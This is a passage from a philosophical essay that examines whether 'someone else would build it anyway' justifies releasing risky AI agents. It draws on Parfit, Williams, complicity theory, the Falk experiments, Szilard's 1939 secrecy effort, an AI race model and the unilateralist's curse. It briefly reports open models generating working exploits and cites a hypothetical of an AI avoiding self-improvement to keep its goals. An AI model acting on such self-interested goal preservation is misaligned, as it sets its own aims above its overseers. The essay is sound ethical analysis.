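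These side effects matter, and anyone who accepts line 3 should check for them first. But Glover admits that they won't always be enough to justify refusing. He imagines a scientist who has no influence on colleagues, a large family to support and hardly any chance of other work. In that case the side effects may favour taking the job. An anonymous hobbyist has as little influence as this scientist, but can refuse with much less hardship.

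Another possible objection concerns fairness. Lyons compared voters to men pushing a car up a hill, where six are enough and eight have offered. Glover replies that a man who stops pushing makes the work harder for the others, whereas a voter who stays at home burdens nobody. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of lecture notes on the essay, this misses the point, because people who care about fairness think shirking is bad even when nobody has to work harder. Similarly, developers who held back a risky tool could reasonably call it unfair if someone else published it and got the attention, even if the tool was bound to come out.

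### Parfit's two killers

Kagan (2011) explains why consequentialists themselves should find such cases troubling. If enough people act in a certain way, the result is bad, but no one person's act seems to make a difference to it. If so, judging each act by its effects gives no grounds for criticising any of them, although something has plainly gone wrong.

In *Reasons and Persons*, the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) imagines two people, X and Y, who shoot him at the same moment. Either bullet alone would have killed him, so X and Y can each truthfully say that he would have died anyway. If each is responsible only for the difference he made, neither has harmed Parfit. Parfit argues that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together do harm. X and Y act wrongly because he would have lived if neither had fired.

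This principle needs a limit, because Parfit would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently. He therefore says that the people who together do the harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it by all acting differently, which excludes Astaire.

The limit also clears people who do a harm that someone else has already made inevitable. In another of Parfit's cases, X has tricked him into drinking a poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save another person's life by doing something that will also kill Parfit at once and without pain. Parfit thinks that Y should do it. X alone is the smallest group, because Parfit would have lived if X had acted differently, and Y makes nothing worse for him. So it sometimes matters a great deal that the harm was coming anyway. But X had already given Parfit the poison when Y acted, while a developer who says that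 a stranger would have built the same agent is talking about something that has not happened yet, and is usually not saving anybody's life.

Two hobbyists who independently publish the same dangerous agent on the same day are in the position of the two killers, and both act wrongly under Parfit's principle. The replacement argument usually concerns a slightly different situation, in which one hobbyist has published and a second has done nothing so far but would have published if the first had not. If both had acted differently, the first would have held back, the second would have published, and the harm would still have happened. Read literally, Parfit's test therefore implies that no group did the harm, even though one person wrote the tool that did it. It seems more sensible to say that the first hobbyist caused the harm, and that a person can cause something that would have happened anyway,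 but this conclusion no longer rests on the principle about sets of acts.

### The best defence of the argument

Parfit himself gave up the principle in *What We Together Do*, a rough draft dated March 1988. He writes that "the mistake was mine" and that there is never any need to appeal to what people do together. The draft contains the best case for judging each person only by the difference they make.

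When I decide what to do, other people's choices are part of my circumstances. Parfit compares the possible outcomes to a landscape in which higher ground is better. Someone acts wrongly if they could have reached higher ground by acting differently. The two killers are standing in a flat valley, where neither could have got any higher by moving alone, although they could have by moving together. They may have acted wrongly as a pair even if neither did so individually, just as several weak people can be strong together. But only individuals can make decisions or deserve blame.

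This becomes a serious argument when applied to a developer. If the harm is certain to happen anyway, to the same people and to the same extent, then holding back burdens the developer and protects nobody. Anyone who still thinks the developer should hold back needs to explain for whose sake.

But Parfit's theory also makes the argument much harder to use. He distinguishes what is objectively right, given all the facts, from what is subjectively right, given what the person has reason to believe. Suppose floodwater is rising and ten miners are trapped in one of two shafts, but rescuers can't tell which. Closing one gate would save all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. Closing a second gate would do the reverse, and closing a third would save nine either way. The rescuers should close the third gate, even though they know that closing one of the other two would save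 all ten. Parfit thinks people should go by subjective rightness when they decide what to do or whom to blame.

If a developer releases a dangerous agent and learns a month later that a rival was about to do the same, the discovery doesn't excuse the release. When the developer acted, they had no reason to expect that someone else would release such an agent, and on the evidence they had, their release would do a great deal of harm.

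Subjective rightness also depends on probabilities. The expected value of an act is the sum of its possible effects, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a tool will harm a thousand people, and its developer is 95% sure that someone else would release it. There is a 5% chance that the developer alone is responsible for a thousand victims, so in expectation the release harms 50 people. Parfit had argued similarly that nuclear engineers would be wrong to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people. The defence in the draft is only as good as the developer's evidence that someone else would release the tool, and a vague feeling that somebody eventually will is not good evidence.

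The view in the draft still seems to imply that the killer does nothing wrong by shooting if he somehow knows for certain that the other bullet will hit. Most people will find this very hard to believe. Glover's partial answer is that people confuse judging an act with judging the person who did it. Someone willing to shoot a man for no good reason has a dreadful character, even if the other bullet would have killed the man anyway. A consequentialist can accept this and blame the killer, which means giving up line 6 of the argument to keep line 4.

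### Complicity

People who study complicity mostly reject line 4 as well. In *Complicity* (2000), the American philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people who intentionally take part in what a group does are accountable for it, regardless of how much difference they make. He discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which so many aircraft took part that the city would have burned even if any one crew had not flown. Kutz thinks each crew member is still accountable, because each intended to play a part in burning the city.

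This fits the deepfake volunteers quite well, since they were deliberately working together on one tool, though few of them intended the abuse. It fits a lone hobbyist badly, because someone who writes an agent at home while strangers write similar ones hasn't joined them in anything. Writing about consumers in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, Katz similarly finds it hard to regard buying from a company that does wrong as joining a group action.

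In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin count a person as complicit if they knowingly contribute to somebody else's wrong, even if they don't share the wrongdoer's purpose. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how much they contributed, and how freely and knowingly they did so. They deserve more if they also shared the wrongdoer's aim. Katz applies this to purchases and argues that a shopper can contribute causally to a wrong even when so many others are buying that one purchase makes no difference. But the contribution is so small that it is unclear why the shopper should mind.

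When an operator uses an agent to harass somebody, the developer can't claim that their contribution was small, because they wrote the agent that did it and the one a stranger would have written played no part. So on Lepora and Goodin's account, the fact that someone else would have built the tool does very little to reduce the developer's complicity, provided that the developer knew how people were likely to use it.

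Being complicit is not always the wrong choice, though. Lepora and Goodin discuss the aid agencies that fed Rwandan refugees in Zaire after the genocide of 1994. The men who had organised the killing controlled the camps and lived off the aid. Agencies could stop helping these men only by leaving, which meant abandoning hungry people. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity counts against an action, but that a good enough reason can outweigh it. The certainty that someone else would have built the system could be part of such a reason, but the developer would also have to name some good that the release does.

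A developer who was permitted to release the tool may still have to deal with what it does afterwards. Anyone it hurts can turn only to that developer, because the person who would otherwise have built it never did, and so can't fix a fault, warn users or apologise.

### What people do with the excuse

The economists Armin Falk, Thomas Neuber and Nora Szech tested how people behave when they can tell themselves that the harm will happen anyway. They recruited 252 people in Bonn, mostly students, and offered each €10 to let a healthy young mouse die. Participants first read a description of how the mouse would be gassed and watched a video of the process. In one condition, each person decided alone about one mouse. In the other, groups of eight people voted at the same time on the fate of eight mice. Anyone who voted to kill received €10, and a single vote to kill meant that all eight mice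 died.

Among people deciding alone, 46.0% took the money, compared with 58.6% of those in groups, even though a group member's vote could kill eight mice instead of one. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 25. Every mouse in every group died. Participants were much less willing to kill if they thought it likely that everyone else would spare the mice, making their own vote decisive.

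Falk and colleagues repeated the experiment with a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer in place of the mouse. Of people deciding alone, 39.7% took €10 and cancelled the donation. In groups of eight, where one selfish choice cancelled all eight donations, 58.3% did so, and no group donated. In another version, people chose one after another and could see the earlier choices. Once somebody had cancelled the donation, nearly everyone after them took the money.

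| What people chose between | Took the money when alone | Took the money in groups of eight | Groups that avoided the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| €10 or the life of a mouse | 46.0% | 58.6% | None |
| €10 or a €15 donation | 39.7% | 58.3% | None |

Almost everyone who voted to kill could have truthfully said afterwards that the mice would have died anyway. But this was true only because others in the group had also voted to kill, some of them presumably for the same reason. If all eight had refused, the mice would have lived. Developers who accept the replacement argument can likewise make it true for each other that someone else would have built the system.

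Glover considered the objection that his way of reasoning would be disastrous if everybody adopted it. He replied in part that the problem would correct itself to some extent. If people stop voting because one vote makes no difference, each remaining vote will matter more, and intelligent people will notice. This works for voting, but the replacement argument reinforces itself, because the more people are willing to build a harmful tool, the less difference any one refusal makes. When Falk and colleagues gave the charity groups a surprise second round, the share who took the money rose by another 12.5 percentage points, while it hardly changed among people deciding alone.

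The mice were surplus laboratory animals that the laboratory would have gassed if there had been no experiment, so even the people who decided alone had killed an animal that was going to die. Participants learned this only at the end, after they had chosen. Most people would say that the mice's expected fate does nothing to excuse them, as Parfit's distinction between objective and subjective rightness would suggest.

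Psychologists have studied how people judge others who could have been replaced. Wu and Gerstenberg (2024), in *If not me, then who?*, described a village where building a ship takes one carpenter, one blacksmith and one tailor. The ship always got built. What varied was how many other villagers with the same trade could have stepped in. If each possible replacement *i* would have said yes with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that at least one of them would have done so is

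replaceability = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

If three possible replacements each have a 25% chance of being available, the chance that at least one is available is 58%. If each has a 75% chance, it is 98%. Wu and Gerstenberg predicted that people would hold a craftsperson less responsible for the ship as the chance of finding a replacement rose.

In their first experiment, 50 people rated the craftspeople's responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100. As predicted, ratings fell as the number of replacements went up, with the largest drop between having no replacement and having one. The differences were small on this scale, and the average rating was still about 74. For 18 of the 50 people, a model in which replacements didn't matter fitted their judgements better. One participant explained that the ship needed all three trades, so everyone had an equal share in it, regardless of how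 many others were available.

All the main experiments had good outcomes, so they measured something closer to credit than to blame. Wu and Gerstenberg expect blame to follow the same pattern and cite earlier work by Falk and Szech in support, but they did not test this. Another 50 people in the first experiment rated gears in a machine instead of craftspeople, and they too gave a gear less responsibility when there were spares. A gear can't be morally guilty, and Wu and Gerstenberg accordingly say that their model is about causal responsibility and that moral responsibility also depends on things such as what a person intended.

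Neither experiment can show whether the replacement argument is sound. Falk and colleagues measured what people do when offered €10, and people often do things they think are wrong. Even if every participant in Bonn had sincerely believed that the group excused them, they could all have been mistaken, and the objections from Parfit and Kutz would still need an answer. The results are more useful as a warning that people accept this excuse more easily when they have something to gain. A hobbyist about to publish an impressive agent stands to gain attention and perhaps a job offer.

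### George and the keener chemist

So far, the replacement has been no worse than the builder. According to the careful-builder argument, one ought to build the thing oneself because the replacement would be worse. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave the classic example in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, but he is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and their small children are suffering from the strain. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons.

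George says he can't accept, because he is opposed to such weapons. The older man answers that if George refuses, the job will go to another young chemist, who has no scruples and would push the research along with more zeal. He admits he is offering George the job partly because this other man alarms him.

A utilitarian, who wants the most well-being overall, will tell George to take the job. His family will be better off, the weapons will be developed more slowly, and the only reason against it is George's distress. Williams objects less to this answer than to the idea that it is obvious.

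Williams thinks utilitarianism misunderstands responsibility. For a utilitarian, George is just as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does, so if he refuses, the zealous chemist's work counts against him. Williams believes that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions, and that the zealous chemist's work is mainly that chemist's responsibility.

Williams also thinks that the utilitarian answer attacks George's integrity, by which he means something closer to wholeness than to honesty. People build their lives around certain commitments, and opposing these weapons is one of George's. A utilitarian has to treat it as one more preference to weigh, which George must drop whenever other people's plans change the total. George should stay out of weapons research if the zealous chemist emigrates but spend his career in it if the man applies for the job, so his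 own convictions have very little to do with what he does.

Glover replied to this objection using Williams's other famous example. A traveller, Jim, arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty prisoners. They offer to free the other nineteen if he shoots one himself. Glover thinks that if Jim refused in order to keep his integrity, he would be valuing his own purity above nineteen lives. He recalls a story from Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov*, in which an angel uses an onion, the only thing a wicked old woman ever gave away, to pull her out of a lake of fire. Other sinners catch hold of her, and the onion breaks when she kicks them off because she thinks it belongs to her alone.

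Glover adds that strong moral feelings can be mistaken. An atheist with a religious upbringing may feel guilty about staying in bed on a Sunday, and is right to ignore the guilt. George could likewise decide that his disgust doesn't fit his other beliefs, and remain a whole person.

This is a powerful reply in Jim's case, and Williams himself thought that Jim should probably accept, but it is weaker in George's. Jim does one terrible thing and sees nineteen people go free, whereas George has to go to work every day for years, and he delays the weapons only if he keeps doing the job less well than the other man would. In his discussion of side effects, Glover describes a scientist who joins a weapons laboratory meaning to work slowly, but not so slowly that he gets fired. That scientist has to deceive people constantly, which Glover thinks is much harder to justify than a single lie, because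 dishonesty in one part of life tends to spread to the others. Glover also thinks that a person who comes to despise himself may stop behaving well altogether. So even by utilitarian standards, it is far from obvious that George should accept.

Williams's objection is more convincing as a defence of developers who refuse to build than as a reason to condemn those who do. A developer who thinks a certain kind of agent shouldn't exist has no duty to build a gentler version merely because a stranger is working on a nastier one. But if the gentler version really would prevent the nastier one, a developer with no deep commitment against making it may be doing some good by building it.

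But developers who make this argument have to do what it promises. George's only justification for working in the laboratory is that he would do less damage than the other chemist. A developer who says a careless stranger would have built the system anyway, and then skips the safety testing, loses that justification. Most developers also can't keep a more careless person out, as George does by taking the only job. A hobbyist who publishes a carefully built agent doesn't stop anyone else from publishing a careless one.

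## Would someone less careful build it, and does going first help?

The careful-builder argument depends on predicting that someone else will build the system fairly soon and with less care, and that if the careful developer goes first, that person will either give up or build something safer than they otherwise would have. Williams's George could be fairly sure of this, because the older chemist knew the rival and the laboratory had one job to fill. Most developers are guessing, and they tend to focus on whether a rival exists while giving little thought to whether going first would stop one.

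### Harm with and without a release

A simple model shows how the predictions fit together, leaving out benefits at first. Let *h* be the expected harm of the developer's own release and *L* the expected harm of the less careful builder's release. Let *p* be the chance of the careless release if the developer holds back, and *q* its chance if the developer goes ahead. The expected harm is *pL* if the developer holds back and *h* + *qL* if the developer releases. So releasing lowers expected harm only if

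*h* < (*p* − *q*) × *L*.

With invented values of *h* = 10, *L* = 40 and *p* = 0.8, holding back has an expected harm of 32. If going first deters nearly all rivals, so that *q* = 0.1, releasing has an expected harm of only 14. If most rivals continue anyway and *q* = 0.7, the figure is 38, which is worse than holding back. The two options are equal at *q* = 0.55. In both examples, the developer's system is four times safer than the rival's, and the developer is right that the rival would probably build one if the developer held back. The results differ only because the release changes the rival's behaviour a lot in the first case and very little in the second.

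Publishing code can raise *q*. A rival who would have needed months to build the system can instead copy the code, strip out the safeguards and publish the result. Someone who had no plans to build one may see the demonstration and decide to try. If *q* exceeds *p*, the right-hand side is negative, and the release adds to total harm however safe the developer's own version is. A hosted service gives away less, so it probably raises *q* less.

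Going first can also change *L*. A rival who starts from the careful developer's code may keep its safe defaults, because changing them takes effort. If that cuts *L* from 40 to 30 in the second example, the expected harm is 31 for releasing and 32 for holding back. So a release can help without displacing anybody, though only slightly in this example. But the borrowed code might equally make the rival's system more capable, which would raise *L*.

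The careful-builder argument is weaker when there are many possible rivals, which is the usual reason for thinking that somebody will build the system. Suppose 100 people each have an independent 2% chance of building it. The chance that at least one does, *p*, is 87%. If a careful release persuades half of them to drop the idea, the remaining chance, *q*, is still 64%. With *h* = 10 and *L* = 40, the release prevents about 9 units of harm and causes 10. The argument needs a large gap between *p* and *q*, but having many rivals keeps both high.

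The model adds the harm of the two releases together, which is too pessimistic if the same people would misuse whichever system they found first. It also ignores benefits. If *b* is the expected benefit of the developer's release and *B* that of the rival's, releasing is better on balance if

*b* − *h* + (*p* − *q*) × (*L* − *B*) > 0.

When the release doesn't affect the rival, *p* equals *q* and the second part disappears. The developer can then ignore the careless rival and ask only whether their own system does more good than harm.

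People disagree about how large the benefits of open systems are. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes how Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, used an open model called GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into it. Hugging Face's chief, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the article, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

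The model also leaves out how hospitals would benefit from delay. If a stranger would have released the same tool in six months, the developer who releases it today is still responsible for six months of extra harm. Defenders can do a lot in that time. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the updates. Each attack cost about $1,000. Holding back an attack tool for a few weeks in such a case would give users time to update.

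### How likely and how soon is a second builder?

Science has many famous cases of two people making the same discovery, such as Newton and Leibniz with calculus. In *How common is independent discovery?*, the economist Matt Clancy reviews estimates of how often this happens. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their careers, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5%. A study of structural biology found that more than one team had worked on 2.9% of proteins, and disputes at the US patent office suggest a much lower rate for inventions.

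Clancy then asks what would happen if the discoverer dropped the idea. If a project takes a year and the chance that someone else publishes stays at 2–3% a year, the chance that nobody has published the idea after 20 years is 54–67%. The yearly chance need not stay constant, and Clancy thinks independent discovery is more common for ideas that people already know will be big. But he also describes how American and Soviet mathematicians, largely cut off from each other during the Cold War, missed each other's results for decades. One American had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

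Li, Lin and Wu (2025) conclude the opposite in *Is Science Inevitable?*, that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. They studied 12,564 highly cited papers that had displaced the earlier work they relied on most, meaning that later researchers cited the new paper and stopped citing the old one. In many cases, more than one paper had displaced the same earlier work. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing, for example, each reformulated Kurt Gödel's results in the 1930s.

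This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Two papers can displace the same work without reporting the same discovery, and the second team may have read the first team's paper. Of the 64 papers that *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classes as simultaneous discoveries, 30 were cases of the same authors spreading their findings over several publications. A database of discoveries also can't include discoveries that nobody made.

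Everyone in the field knows that self-improving coding agents are a big idea, so someone else is almost certainly building any ordinary version. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI appeared within weeks of each other, and the Darwin Gödel Machine soon had several successors. A developer with a really unusual design should expect odds closer to Clancy's, and would find it hard to argue that someone else is bound to build the same thing soon.

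The best evidence on how soon a rival would arrive concerns AI models, because some companies keep their best models closed while others publish the weights of models that catch up later. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and calculated that GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in hacking and other cyber skills at 6–7 months.

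The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got similar results for cyber skills. It estimates that open-weight models are four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. AISI regards this lag as time for people with access to the closed models to prepare before anyone can use the same abilities without safeguards. These figures may be too low. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and finds that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

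A company that holds back a model may therefore delay similar models by between a few months and a year. A hobbyist who holds back a scaffold probably causes a shorter delay, because a rival can write one without a data centre. But these figures measure how quickly people reproduce something they know is possible, as outsiders did within months when OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019. They don't measure how long it would take others to build something nobody has yet shown to work.

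### Szilard and Joliot

In 1939 a few physicists had to guess what their rivals would do, and their guesses mattered a great deal. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, was nearly an independent researcher. He had no job, only a three-month guest appointment at Columbia University, and according to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he paid for his experiments with borrowed money. Physicists had just learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. Szilard saw that if each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might be possible, and perhaps a bomb.

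On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a team in Paris. He explained the danger, said that physicists in New York were discussing whether to withhold such results, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), describes what went wrong. Two days after Szilard's letter, Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia, wrote to Joliot that he thought every nuclear physics laboratory was studying fission, but didn't mention secrecy. The French also believed they had competitors everywhere, but only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. No cable came, and in March the French published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

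The Columbia physicists reached the same result in mid-March and sent it to a journal. A few days later, after Szilard had argued for secrecy, they asked the journal to delay printing it. Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Szilard's, cabled Paris on 31 March asking the French to do the same. A group in Washington agreed to withhold its future papers, and leading British physicists supported the plan. The French refused. They doubted that everyone would keep to an agreement which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also thought they might lose the credit and then their funding, and that the Germans would find out anyway. Joliot told Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it would have to cover every laboratory likely to work on the question.

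On 7 April the French submitted an estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The estimate was too high, but its publication convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. A British physicist decided to warn his government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two others wrote to the War Office. According to Weart, the French paper set off official research programmes in both countries.

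In the model's terms, the French thought *p* was close to 1 whatever they did. It was probably much lower for the next few months, since the one group doing the same experiment had offered to wait. Their paper also raised *q* by encouraging the people Szilard feared. A member of the French team, interviewed for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II*, called the rivalry with Fermi "a kind of collaboration by publication", in which each group used the other's results. Still, Joliot's doubts weren't foolish, because a single refusal could end the agreement, as his did.

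A year later, secrecy worked. Fermi and a colleague found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could be used in a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping this quiet, but he did so after a senior colleague at Columbia asked him to. German scientists made their own measurements later in 1940, wrongly concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen, which they never got enough of. Weart thinks that publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The Germans were expert and highly motivated, yet they failed to reproduce a result that anyone at Columbia might have called inevitable. Nobody could have counted on their mistake, but the physicists in New York lost very little by keeping quiet.

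### Would the other builder be less careful?

Some developers are clearly less careful than others. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested GLM-5.2, the open model that Hugging Face used, and found that its safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. They also block fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models CAISI compared it with, though GLM-5.2 may resist hijacking attempts better than other Chinese open models. These results can help a company decide whether to compete with GLM-5.2. A hobbyist who only imagines a rival has no such evidence and can easily assume that the rival is careless, but when two developers each believe the other is less careful, at least one of them is wrong.

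Even a developer who does displace a careless rival has to consider what the rival will do next. Todd (2012) makes this point about jobs in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, arguing that people should look beyond the difference between themselves and whoever would otherwise have taken the job. That replacement would have left another job, which a third person would fill, and so on, and people should count the effects at each step. If George takes the laboratory job, the keener chemist will look for another, possibly in a worse laboratory. Similarly, a careless programmer whose agent is no longer worth publishing won't become careful and may build something else. The careful developer could also have used the time to build a tool that detects malicious add-ons.

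Competition can also make careful people careless. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

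Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing to another team is worth *se*. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

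or full safety if that comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. Armstrong and colleagues work out similar formulas for teams that know their own skill and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody's skill known | Each team knows its own | Everyone's skill known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
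| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

At both levels of enmity, a race among five teams is more dangerous than a race between two, except when skill matters much more than cutting corners and each team knows only its own skill. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors. The danger is lowest when nobody knows how skilled any team is. Once teams know their own skill, learning everyone else's adds no danger in these examples, and it reduces the danger when enmity is 0.5.

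The model counts against the careful-builder argument. All its teams equally want to avoid disaster, but they cut corners because they are competing. Someone who joins the race to be the careful one adds another competitor and comes under the same pressure.

The percentages mean little on their own, since Armstrong and colleagues built the model to compare situations. It also assumes that the first team to finish takes everything and that safety measures always slow a team down. A commenter in *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on LessWrong, objects that teams may need some safety for their systems to work in the real world at all. This is true of many hobby projects, because users abandon an agent that deletes their files. Several coding agents can also coexist, so the model fits a race between large laboratories better than one between hobbyists.

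### Jeff Clune's case for building self-improving AI

Jeff Clune, one of the researchers behind the Darwin Gödel Machine, has publicly explained why he builds such systems. Any independent developer might give the same reasons, though Clune is not a hobbyist. He co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, which came out of secrecy in May 2026 with more than $650 million, a valuation of $4.65 billion and fewer than 30 staff, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026).

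In *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, Clune says he takes the dangers extremely seriously but thinks the benefits outweigh them. He thinks superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cure all diseases and create great abundance. He also believes people are certain to build self-improving AI, so the best he can do is help make it safe. He argues that the technology can itself improve safety. He and his colleagues have developed methods that automatically search AI models for surprising abilities and failures, which developers can then fix.

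The last reason is the strongest, because it offers a way to lower *L*. If Clune's methods find a dangerous fault in a rival's model and the rival fixes it, everyone is safer even though the rival keeps developing AI. But people can use these methods to test models that already exist. The essay doesn't explain why developing the methods requires a company whose aim is to build self-improving AI, although Clune could reasonably answer that safety researchers need to understand such systems from the inside.

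Clune's first two reasons don't fit together well. If self-improving AI is inevitable, somebody will build it and cure the diseases whether or not he takes part, so he can take credit only for making the cures arrive sooner or the technology safer. Earlier cures would matter a great deal to parents whose child has leukaemia, but developing the technology sooner also leaves everyone less time to prepare for the risks Clune worries about.

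Even if the technology is inevitable, it could take three years or thirty to arrive. Someone who thinks it is both inevitable and dangerous has a good reason to make it safe but no reason to speed it up. Yet The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million* reports that the company's announcement presents AI that improves itself as "the fastest path to superintelligence". Clune promises that the company will put safety first and increase its efforts as the technology grows more powerful, but he doesn't name any result that would make it stop.

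Salib (2026), in *AI will not want to self-improve*, gives a more unusual reason to doubt inevitability, though not in reply to Clune. Salib argues that an AI able to improve itself would probably avoid doing so because it would worry, as people do, that a more capable AI might not share its goals. Salib admits that this depends on the order in which AI systems acquire certain capabilities. A system might be able to improve itself before it can recognise the danger, or might learn to make its successor share its goals. Even if Salib is right, people could still improve AI themselves, so the argument casts doubt on only one route to more capable AI.

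Clune also has a large financial stake in the conclusion, and the experiments in Bonn suggest that people accept this kind of excuse more readily when they gain by it. His stake isn't evidence that he is wrong, and he worked on these questions for more than a decade before founding the company. He also has experienced colleagues and advisory contacts in several governments, which make him far better placed than most people to make other builders more careful.

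A hobbyist who borrows Clune's argument usually has none of these advantages. Clune is also defending the decision to build a system, which is different from publishing it. His company can keep a system private while looking for faults. A hobbyist who plans an open release needs a separate reason to think that giving careless builders the code will make them safer.

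## Why might a developer's own judgement not be enough?

Developers have to estimate the benefit and harm of a release, and their estimates will be wrong by some amount. These errors don't cancel out across many developers, even if they are too pessimistic as often as too optimistic, because a pessimist who keeps an agent private can't stop an optimist from publishing a similar one.

When any one of several people can act alone, the most optimistic of them decides for everybody, so harmful acts happen too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. He thought a few rabbits could do little harm and would provide some hunting. Plenty of other people could have introduced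 rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. When several companies bid for an oil field, the one with the highest estimate of its value wins, and that estimate is probably too high. Bidders want profit, whereas everyone in Bostrom and colleagues' model wants only the common good. Their estimates aren't biased towards optimism, yet the group still acts too often. Real developers who stand to gain attention or a job offer probably are biased towards optimism, which makes the problem worse.

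### Five developers and a harmful agent

Suppose five developers have each built much the same agent, and releasing it would do more harm than good. The true value of the release is −1, on a scale where 0 means that good and harm balance. None of the developers knows this, so each estimates the value and releases the agent if the estimate is above 0. Each estimate is the true value plus an independent random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of estimates fall between −2 and 0.

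A developer wrongly sees a benefit only if their error is greater than +1, which happens 16% of the time, so each developer has an 84% chance of deciding correctly. The agent stays private only if all five decide correctly, and the chance of that is 0.84⁵, or 42%. The other 58% of the time, at least one of them releases it. With ten developers, the chance of a release is 82%. Wu and Gerstenberg use the same calculation for replaceability.

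Developers are less likely to misjudge a more harmful release, but in a large enough group someone still will. If the true value is −2, a single developer gets it wrong about 2% of the time, but with a hundred developers, at least one releases the agent 90% of the time. Beneficial releases are rarely prevented. If the true value is +1, each developer wrongly holds back 16% of the time, but with five developers, at least one goes ahead more than 99.9% of the time.

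Only people who could release something equivalent count towards these numbers. A developer with a really original design is alone and faces only the ordinary 16% risk of being wrong. But anyone who uses the careful-builder argument, saying that plenty of others could build the same thing, is also saying that the curse is strong. They should then ask why nobody else has released it. The others may have been busy or never thought of it, but some may have considered it and decided against it, which would be evidence that the developer is too optimistic.

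Bostrom and colleagues point out that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo the act, although they may still waste effort undoing it or notice the damage too late. The curse is therefore at its worst for open releases, which developers cannot take back.

### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. When several people are acting for the common good and each could act alone, each should become less willing to do so, until the group as a whole no longer acts too often. The principle is less demanding than its name suggests, since it lets people keep their own opinions and doesn't specify how they should hold back.

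The most obvious remedy is for developers to talk to each other. If the five developers pool what they know and act on the average of their estimates, the errors largely cancel out and they release the harmful agent only about 1% of the time. But developers often don't know who the others are, and people who have heard all the same facts can still disagree. Describing a dangerous system to others is also sometimes harmful in itself.

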